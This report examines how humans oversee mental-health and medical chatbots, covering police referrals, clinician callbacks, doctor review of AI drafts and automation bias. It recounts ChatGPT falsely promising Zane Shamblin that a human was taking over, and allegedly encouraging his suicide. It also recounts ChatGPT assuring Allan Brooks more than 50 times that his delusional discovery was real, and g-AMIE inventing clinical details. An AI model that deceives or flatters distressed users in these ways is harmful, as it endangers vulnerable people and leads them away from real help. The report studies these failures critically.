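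Police reporting can also deter the disclosures it depends on. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which compares the Florida case with Tarasoff, raises the concern that users will censor themselves and that people who need help will stay hidden. The Florida man would probably not have described his plan so fully if he had expected the FBI to read it. As more people learn about such referrals, those who are only venting may continue to write, while those who are planning carefully may be the first to stop.

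These objections are strongest against a broad duty to report worrying talk, and weaker against a narrow duty to act on a credible threat to an identifiable person. The narrow duty would have covered the Florida woman, but may not have covered Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI says it found no imminent planning. For cases like that one, Giansante describes talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police. This would take the decision away from a company worried about setting precedents, but it would also show more private conversations to more strangers.

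Geist would start by requiring companies to publish their referral standards and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. These reports would be more useful if they also covered outcomes, such as how many referrals the police considered credible and how many led officers to question someone harmless. Neither supporters nor critics of a duty to warn can currently show how many attacks it would prevent or how many innocent people it would harm.

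## Handing a user in danger to a live clinician

A clinician is better than most relatives or police officers at judging how much danger someone is in, and can often do it over the phone. Glasner and colleagues believe their study of the Sona chatbot is the first to describe a complete system for bringing in clinicians this way. Sona's clinicians tried to reach people within minutes of an alert, but most never responded.

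### Sona's protocol

Suppose a new user reports on the questionnaire that on several days they have thought they would be better off dead. The app immediately shows a message saying that a member of Sona's team will contact them, and gives the 988 crisis line in case they want help sooner. It also posts an alert in a Slack channel that the clinical team watches. The first available clinician marks the alert with an "eyes" emoji to show colleagues that someone has taken the case, and phones the user. Alerts from conversations go to the same channel.

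On the phone, the clinician goes through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a short standard tool. Its first four questions cover recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the user answers yes to any of them, the clinician asks a fifth question, whether the user is having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes to that question means acute risk. Whether or not the risk is acute, the clinician then assesses the danger in more detail and, if it seems useful, writes a safety plan with the user. The clinician can also suggest services from a list for the user's state.

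If the risk is acute, the clinician tries to keep the user on the phone while a colleague calls the emergency contact the user named when joining. The clinician may also arrange transport to an emergency department. If the team can't confirm that the user is safe, it asks local services for a welfare check.

When a user doesn't answer, the clinician emails them a list of crisis resources and makes up to three more calls over the next three days. The software keeps reminding the clinician until they record an outcome, and all 365 alerts in the study had one.

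Sona scheduled the questionnaire for hours when clinicians were working. They worked weekdays from 8 am to 7:30 pm Eastern time in the first phase of the study, in April 2026, and around the clock from Monday to Friday in the second phase, in July. But users can disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot at any time, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

### Most people didn't respond

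| Second phase of the Sona study | People | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first questionnaire | 650 | – |
| Triggered at least one alert within 30 days | 172 | 26% |
| Responded to a clinician | 73 | 42% |
| Completed the risk questions | 53 | 73% |
| Made a safety plan | 15 | 28% |

Not everyone needed a safety plan, so the last row isn't a failure rate. The serious problem is that 99 people triggered an alert but never spoke or wrote to a clinician. Calling them sooner would probably have made little difference, because clinicians started trying to reach people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert (median 7 minutes). The researchers could calculate the delay for only 91 of the 284 alerts, so some slow responses may be missing. In the first phase, the average delay was 11.2 minutes, and clinicians reached only 25 of 81 people.

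Email achieved almost nothing. Of the 56 people who didn't answer the phone in the first phase, two acknowledged the email. For the second phase, Sona's team added text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, compared with 58 by phone and five by email. (The records don't give the method for the other seven.)

The share of people reached rose from 31% to 42%, but text messages may not explain all of the increase. People in the second phase could trigger several alerts, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them. Per alert, the success rate rose only from 31% to 35%. People in the second phase also had more severe symptoms, and clinicians worked longer hours.

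Text messages did reach the one person the study found to be at acute risk. This person had triggered an alert on joining, but clinicians couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The person again didn't answer the phone but replied to texts, disclosing current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.

The person declined the longer assessment and the safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and the service sent local police. The person told the officers that they did not intend to kill themselves, and stayed at home with information about local services. The crisis service followed up. The protocol worked, but only a month after the first alert, so the 11-minute response would not have helped if the person had been in the same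 danger on the first day.

Many of those who didn't respond to a clinician kept using the chatbot. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached had at least one more conversation with Sona, as did 55 of the 99 in the second phase. Clinicians weren't using the chatbot to contact these people, but it could tell them that a counsellor tried to call yesterday and ask whether a text would be easier. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try prompts or screening questions in the chatbot for people who don't respond, provided that researchers test them first.

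### What users thought, and whether it helped

The researchers interviewed seven people whom clinicians had contacted. Several found the contact reassuring, even if they hadn't felt they needed help. One said it "made me respect the app more" because it showed that someone was monitoring what users told the AI. Another liked knowing that people were concerned about them.

They were also surprised, including some who remembered the app's warning that a clinician might call. One had expected an automated message at most. Another felt uneasy about giving emergency contacts to "a person who called me out of the blue". They suggested a separate page about calls at sign-up, rather than a line in the terms of service, and an estimate of when the call would come. Both changes would be easy to make and might persuade more people to answer. But all seven had already responded to a clinician, and the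 people who ignored the calls may have felt differently.

The study can't show whether the calls made anyone safer, because everyone who triggered an alert was supposed to get one. In the second phase, 83 people who had reported suicidal thoughts at the start completed the questionnaire again after 30 days, and 45 of them no longer reported any. In the first phase, when clinicians had reached less than a third of the people who reported suicidal thoughts, 22 of 47 improved in the same way. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some people will feel better a month after a bad result even without a call.

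Researchers would find it hard to justify a trial in which half the people at risk got no call. They could instead compare two forms of contact, such as texting first and phoning first, and measure how many people respond and how they are doing a month later.

They could also test whether to involve a clinician the person already knows. In the second phase, 44 of the 73 people who responded said they already had mental health support. Glasner and colleagues suggest that, when it is safe, the user's own therapist may be a better choice than emergency services.

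### How many clinicians this takes

Conversations with 650 people produced 50 alerts over 30 days, or one a day for every 390 users. A service with 100,000 similar users would get about 256 alerts a day. If each took half an hour, including failed calls and notes, the service would need 128 clinician-hours a day.

That is an average of 5.3 clinicians busy at any moment, but six on duty would not be enough, because alerts come at random and several can arrive at once. Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula called Erlang C. It gives these results for 256 half-hour cases a day:

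| Clinicians always on duty | Clinician-hours a day | Average wait for a free clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 144 | 32 minutes |
| 7 | 168 | 7 minutes |
| 8 | 192 | 2.5 minutes |

Keeping eight clinicians on duty at all times would take about 34 full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The formula assumes that alerts are equally likely at every hour, so a service whose users are most often in distress late at night would need more staff then and fewer in the morning.

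Questionnaires add far more work. The study's 234 questionnaire alerts would scale to 1,200 a day for 100,000 users, if everyone answered the questions on joining and again a month later. Glasner and colleagues propose a graduated response. The app could ask the more specific risk questions itself, and a clinician could immediately contact only those at acute risk. This would eliminate most of the calls, since the study found only one such person. But it would depend on people being as honest with an app as with a clinician, which the study didn't test.

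The figure of 256 alerts a day could be too high or too low. Glasner and colleagues recruited through websites that offer paid research studies, so participants hadn't necessarily come looking for help. The second phase required a minimum level of symptoms, which probably raised the number of alerts. But almost all participants had jobs, and employed people have a lower risk of suicide.

A general assistant would probably get fewer alerts per user. OpenAI estimates the rate for ChatGPT at 0.15% of users a week. At that rate, 100,000 users would produce about 21 cases a day, or 11 hours of work at half an hour per case. But ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week, and their cases would take 900,000 hours a week. If clinicians spent 30 hours a week on these cases, OpenAI would need 30,000 of them, even with a detector that never raised a false alarm. A company of that size could offer live clinicians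 only to a small share of the people it flags.

### Reading the conversation first

Clinicians can save time by reading the conversation before deciding whether to call the user. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach at Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH safety test. Over two weeks, 10 of 125 users (8%) triggered an alert. A clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours and decided that none required a phone call.

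Five of the alerts were for possible self-harm. The users had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or a loved one, or had said they felt like a burden, but none had expressed suicidal thoughts. Phoning all five would have wasted time and might have alarmed them.

At the same rate, 100,000 users would trigger about 570 alerts a day, more than twice as many as Sona's conversations would. But if each conversation took five minutes to read, that would be only 48 hours of work a day. The drawback is that two hours is a long delay for someone in immediate danger.

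The pilot also shows little about how the system would handle a real emergency. The researchers excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, anyone with a serious mental illness and anyone in therapy. They also set the detector to flag conversations liberally and paid participants to use the chatbot for an hour a week, so the alert rate might differ in ordinary use.

The same caution applies to the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, a randomised test of Therabot published in 2025, in which researchers monitored the conversations. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* says no adverse events were noted in the trial. It also describes a smaller pilot of another chatbot, in which therapists could watch the exchanges and no alerts occurred. These results are encouraging for chatbots under close supervision, but they don't show that the same products would be safe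 without it.

A company also can't tell from a report of no adverse events how often staff had to step in, and it needs to know that before deciding how many people to hire. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review that includes Therabot, found that trials reported adverse events inconsistently and often not at all.

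### When a human is already in the chat

Supportiv, an anonymous service where people with similar problems talk in small groups, has a trained moderator in every chat, so it doesn't have to phone anyone when a user may be in danger. An AI model alerts the moderator to messages that may be suicidal. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used the moderators' judgment as the benchmark for the model and found that only 46% of its flags were correct. A false alarm does little harm, though, because the moderator is already in the chat and can ask the user.

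The moderator asks the user, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" If the answer is unclear, the moderator asks whether the user can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours. In cases of active suicidal thoughts, moderators began these questions an average of 71 seconds after the model's flag. They shared crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last question. Shukla and colleagues say moderators and other users spent most of that interval talking to the person and trying to calm them.

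After this quick human response, however, the person gets an ordinary referral. Supportiv removes them from the group and shows them a page of links to hotlines and emergency services, as it did with 5,472 users in 2024. The study measured how other users' moods changed during chats but excluded these users because the referral had interrupted their conversations. It therefore can't show whether they contacted anyone or felt abandoned on losing the group. The study's authors are all current or former Supportiv employees.

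Supportiv's moderators aren't clinicians, but a service that employed clinicians could use the same arrangement. The person would keep typing in the same window and wouldn't have to answer a call from an unknown number to talk to the clinician.

### Whether a personal introduction helps

Sona's call isn't a warm handoff, because nobody introduces the clinician to the user. Such introductions seem to help in health care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

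Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2023), in *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, tested whether an introduction still works over video. They asked 560 undergraduates in Canada to imagine being patients on a Zoom call with their doctor. Each student watched one of three videos. In the first, the doctor introduced a mental health provider from the same practice during the call. In the second, the doctor booked a later appointment with that provider. In the third, the doctor referred the student to an outside clinic.

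Students who saw the introduction had 42% higher odds of expecting to accept the referral, and 87% higher odds of expecting to stay in treatment, than those who saw the outside referral. The later appointment also raised the odds of expecting to stay, by 34%, so some of the benefit came from having the provider in the same practice. About four in five students said they would accept the referral, whichever video they saw, but they were responding to an imaginary situation, and people in real distress may be less willing.

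Studies of actual behaviour have found bigger differences, though for other kinds of help. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* reviews programmes that help patients with problems such as childcare and heating costs. In one study, the share of patients who connected with a service rose from 5% to 75% after the programme switched from indirect to direct referrals.

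People can be willing to talk to a helper and still not follow the helper's referral. In another study in the review, a programme added an on-site advocate, and 33% of its patients connected with the advocate, compared with 4% of the control group. But 21% used the service they had been referred to, compared with 17% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Introductions also take time. A family doctor quoted in *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment*, a study of care for post-traumatic stress, said a warm handoff takes an extra 10 to 15 minutes. For 256 alerts a day, that would add 43 to 64 hours of work. A chatbot could do much of the introducing itself by telling the user the clinician's name, showing them a short summary of the conversation to correct or refuse, and staying in the chat until the clinician had written. None of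 these studies tested that.

### eBridge: counsellors online, few takers

The closest large trial, reported in *Electronic Bridge to Mental Health for College Students* (King, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2022), screened about 40,000 students at four American universities. It randomised 3,363 who had at least two risk factors, such as a past suicide attempt and current depression, and weren't in treatment. Both groups could see feedback on their answers and a list of local services. Students in the eBridge group could also exchange confidential messages online with a counsellor, who tried to help them decide about treatment but did not treat them.

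Only 21% of the eBridge group wrote to a counsellor, and half of those wrote only once, even though counsellors sent up to two messages to students who hadn't replied. Six months later, 31.1% of the eBridge group had received treatment, compared with 31.9% of the control group.

The students who wrote to a counsellor were more likely to get treatment. Those who wrote at least twice had 57% higher odds than the control group. But they were also more depressed and more willing to seek help from the start, so many of them might have found treatment anyway.

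The counsellors may have helped the students who wrote to them, but too few wrote for this to matter much across the whole group. If writing to a counsellor raised a student's chance of treatment by ten percentage points, the group's rate would rise by only about two points, because only 21% wrote. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of nearly three. Students in the control group also saw their feedback automatically, while those in the eBridge group had to click to see it, which may have hidden some benefit.

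These were students at raised risk who had answered a survey, and the counsellors' replies could take a while. Someone already in a conversation about suicide might be more willing to talk to a clinician who can answer at once. Counsellors at one university reported that some students asked whether they were "a bot". King and colleagues suggest that photographs and short biographies might show more clearly that the counsellors are real people.

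### When no human is coming

A chatbot can also claim that a human is taking over when nobody is. Such a false handoff is part of the lawsuit that Zane Shamblin's parents have brought against OpenAI. Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, killed himself on 25 July 2025 after a long conversation with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the case as part of a coordinated proceeding in California.

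CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed many of the chats. Their article, *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, describes an exchange from early July in which Shamblin suggested it was okay not to want to exist. ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and said that this person was trained to support people in such moments. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it couldn't and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

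On the night he died, Shamblin spent more than four hours telling ChatGPT about his plan to kill himself. Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that near the end, ChatGPT sent him five messages promising to connect him with a human. Only one mentioned the 988 line, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT notified nobody. OpenAI told CNN that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the details. It also pointed to its October 2025 update to how ChatGPT handles distress.

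The complaint also accuses ChatGPT of encouraging Shamblin's suicide throughout the conversation, so a real handoff might not have saved him. But the false promise was also dangerous, because someone who believes help is coming has a reason to wait instead of calling a crisis line or a friend. Shamblin had already learned that the message was false, so it was unlikely to comfort him on the last night, and he might not have believed a genuine offer in the same words.

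False handoffs may also make people less likely to trust real ones. Sona's users were surprised that a person called, and one said their experience with other apps had led them to expect otherwise. A user who has waited for a human who never came has good reason to ignore the next offer, even if it comes from a service that employs clinicians.

The company can prevent this by barring the language model from announcing handoffs and having the app announce them only after a clinician has accepted the case. At Sona, the "eyes" emoji already marks that moment, so it could trigger a message telling the user who will call and when. Until then, the app should say only that it has asked for someone. If nobody is on duty, as at Sona on a Saturday night, it should say so and give the user a crisis line they can contact straight away.

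## Having a clinician check the chatbot's medical advice

A clinician can also protect users without speaking to them, by checking the chatbot's medical advice before they rely on it. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking their antidepressants. The chatbot asks about the drug, the dose and how long they have taken it, then drafts an answer and queues it for a doctor. The doctor approves the draft, edits it, or rejects it and contacts the user. This assumes that the doctor will notice when a draft is wrong.

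### Every case, a sample or only the flagged ones

A company can have clinicians review every draft, a random sample, or only the drafts that its software flags as risky. In an invented example, a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, and 50 contain a serious error. The software flags 60% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see.

| What clinicians review | Drafts read | Errors corrected | Errors that reach users |
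|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| A random 10% | 100 | 4 | 46 |
| Flagged drafts only | 125 | 24 | 26 |

Reviewing a sample of drafts protects few users, but it takes little work and gives an estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong. Reviewing flagged drafts prevents far more harm for similar work, provided the software can detect its own mistakes, which it may not be able to do. In the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots' confidence was high in every emergency they under-triaged. A company that relies on flags therefore also needs to review a sample of the unflagged drafts to find the mistakes that were not flagged.

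The timing of the review also matters, because a doctor who reviews advice the next day can phone the patient to correct it but can't stop the patient from acting on it that night. One of the strictest arrangements is at the telehealth company Alan, whose chatbot Mo answers patients directly. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* that a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation, which means every chat requires a doctor's time.

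### Google's test with actors

Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, wanted doctors to be able to oversee a chatbot without watching its conversations live. They adapted AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, so that it takes the patient's history but gives no diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. When AMIE has asked enough, it ends the chat and writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reviews the note and message alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

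The researchers tested this version, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a family doctor who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take the history without giving advice and write a note. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors judged the results.

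| | g-AMIE | Family doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Evaluators rated the overall result favourably, after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Another AI model marked the diagnoses in the second row. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the humans, who had no training in this unusual way of working. Doctors normally tell patients what they think as they go along. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

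Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full consultation by text. But the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. The saving compared with a spoken appointment could also be smaller, because typing is slow.

The reviewing doctors approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. However, their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' notes, which were worse to begin with, improved the diagnosis in 10 to 12 cases. The evaluators judged the reviewing doctor's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases.

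The reviewers weren't necessarily careless. Some edited with billing or other clinicians in mind, and the evaluators may have wanted something different from a note. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they complained that they couldn't easily contact the patient, which a doctor with doubts would often do first.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did suggest to patients what might be wrong, for them to discuss with their doctor, and nobody approved the suggestions first. Instead, a doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger. The doctor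 corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They commented in three cases, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and at the top for 55. These are good results, but zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of stops as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and it excluded emergencies and mental-health complaints. It also used more of doctors' time, because a supervisor sat through each chat.

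The second check was less reliable. The clinic's doctors were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read either. Research staff emailed the documents, and some doctors found that reading them outside their usual preparation time meant reviewing the same patient twice. A chatbot built into the clinic's records might avoid both problems.

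### A doctor who may never have looked

Doctors already work with AI suggestions at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles that the hospital group Cedars-Sinai runs with the company K Health. K Health's chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A doctor then handles the visit and makes the decisions.

In 2025, Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and colleagues compared the AI's first recommendations with the doctors' final ones in 461 visits for problems such as coughs, urinary symptoms and sore eyes. The AI's advice was more accurate and closer to medical guidelines than the doctor's in more than 20% of the visits (Medical Economics, 2025). K Health funded the work (Tel Aviv University, *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?*).

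The doctors may not have known they were overruling the AI, so the result may not be an argument against letting them do so. They had to scroll down to see the AI's treatment suggestions, and whether they did is "the major uncertainty of this study", according to Caroline Goldzweig, one of its senior authors, quoted in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. If a doctor read a good suggestion and rejected it, the problem is the doctor's judgment, but if the doctor never saw it, nobody reviewed the AI's advice, even though a clinician was formally in charge of every case. The clinic could have distinguished these cases by recording which parts of the screen each doctor opened.

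### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. The state plans to withdraw doctors from the process in stages. The program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications, but no controlled substances or injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the patient reports worrying symptoms, two drugs might interact, or anything else raises a safety flag (Medical Economics, 2026).

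In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Published accounts disagree about what follows:

| Account | Review before sending | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company | The first 250 patients | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients, then a monthly review |
| Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from a law firm | The first 250 renewals in each class of drug | About 10%, chosen at random |
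| Fierce Healthcare | All cases in phase one | 10% of cases in phase two, then random sampling |

If the list contained 20 classes of drug, Dinsmore's version would require doctors to approve 5,000 renewals before the AI could act alone. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and the doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and found the rest overly cautious. At these rates, the AI would approve 720 of 1,000 requests, including about 65 that the first doctor would not have approved without more information. If doctors reviewed only a random 10% afterwards, they would see six or seven of those 65.

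Most of the 65 cases might be harmless. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually found the renewal fine. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most, according to the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Either the first or the second doctor approved of 97% of the AI's renewals.

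That 97% is biased in the AI's favor, however, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the other 91%. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a symptom. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun.

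Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but would probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

The medical board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, pointing out that a doctor still approved every renewal. By October, Utah's experiment also included pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

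### Whether reviewers catch errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested reviewers by asking 20 primary care doctors to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them where necessary. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

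In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts containing four errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

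Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions without enough scrutiny, and it gets worse as those suggestions become more reliable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suspect that reading one good draft after another made the doctors less vigilant. In a real service, where perhaps one draft in a hundred is dangerous, a reviewer would have even less reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

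The study was a small simulation with fictional patients, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would at work. All of them worked from drafts, so the study also can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. But a result this poor changes the earlier example. If reviewers read all 1,000 drafts and caught only a third of the errors, 33 would reach users. If careful reviewers read only the 125 flagged drafts and caught 80% of the errors in them, a total of 26 would reach users.

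Human review works better in some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A transcription error often produces a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a wrong reply to a patient can read well. *For the record* also notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child both had omissions.

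Reviewers can also make good drafts worse, as some did in the g-AMIE study. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils. Review raises the number of correct answers only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × h. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer corrects a third of them, review does more harm than good once the reviewer spoils more than 3.7% of the good drafts. If only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to 0.34%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although catching one missed blood clot is worth many clumsy edits. As chatbots improve, a mediocre reviewer will have fewer errors to catch and may eventually introduce more than they correct.

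Review doesn't reliably save time either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit those they did use, and saved time in some studies but not in others. More recently, Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). Doctors who are short of time could send the drafts without checking them.

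### Warnings that clinicians ignored

A large study in Kenya reversed the roles and had AI check the clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes during each visit. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant advice they could open or ignore, and a red warning, which they had to acknowledge before continuing, meant a serious problem.

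Having to acknowledge a warning did not make clinicians act on it. At first, 35–40% of visits at Penda ended with a red warning unresolved, both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it. The software ran silently for the second group, so Penda could count the warnings they would have seen. Penda's managers checked the warnings and found that they were generally good.

Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. It also fixed delays that had made warnings arrive too late. The share left unresolved fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

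Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the visits. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the coaching began, they made 12.7% fewer. The software got faster and clinicians gained practice at about the same time as the coaching, so it's unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI funded the study and helped run it.

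Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Even among visits that ended with a green tick, the raters found treatment errors in about a third.

Two findings from the Nairobi study apply equally to doctors who review a chatbot. First, clinicians found it awkward to act on a warning once they had told the patient what would happen next, so a check has to come before the patient hears the advice. Second, despite the coaching, the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study, which an average for the whole staff would have hidden. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying attention.

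### Making the review real

Clinicians need enough time to review each case. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. At that pace, a service with 100,000 drafts a day would need 7,500 hours of review a day, or 1,000 clinicians reading for seven and a half hours each. A company that can't afford this is better off reviewing fewer drafts properly than all of them in a few seconds each. It can also record how long each draft stays open. A 1,000-word transcript takes about four minutes to read, so a doctor who approves it after 20 seconds has not read it all.

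The errors a reviewer can find depend on the **evidence shown**. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, then wrote that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor who saw only the note could not have known about the pain, but the screen also showed the transcript. The transcript can be incomplete too, because patients sometimes forget to mention a drug or an illness. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI policy office considered whether to require Doctronic to see patients' existing health records. The state's slides for the medical board list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot.

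Doctors who read the patient's answers and note their own opinion before seeing the AI's draft can't simply go along with it. Comparing their opinions with the draft would also give a less biased measure of agreement than showing doctors the draft and asking whether they accept it. Working in this order takes longer, so a company might ask for it only in a sample of cases.

**Planted test errors** turn Biro and colleagues' experiment into a routine check. The company occasionally puts a draft with a known, serious error into the queue, counts how many reviewers catch it, and blocks the message if someone approves it. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. The tests measure their performance and give them a reason to stay alert when the chatbot is nearly always right. Estimating the catch rate well takes a fair number of tests. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the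 true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The errors should include omissions, because typing mistakes are too easy to catch.

Finally, the company needs a **record of how often drafts change**, for each reviewer and each type of case. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for similar monthly figures on how often doctors agree with the AI, with renewals and refusals counted separately. A low rate of changes can mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them, and the planted errors help to tell which. If a reviewer who changes almost nothing still catches nearly every planted error, the drafts are probably good, but if the reviewer misses most of them, they are approving drafts unread.

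Some studies of drafted messages count the words clinicians change, but this is a poor measure of whether the changes matter. Replacing "next week" with "today" could save a patient's life, while rewriting a whole paragraph might only make it shorter. A better measure is to show other doctors both versions, without saying which was edited, and ask which they would rather a patient received.

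## Getting a second opinion from another model

After asking a different chatbot, a Canadian named Allan Brooks came to doubt the delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged. The New York Times told his story in August 2025, and DT Next reprinted it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over 21 days in May, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had found a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him the discovery was real.

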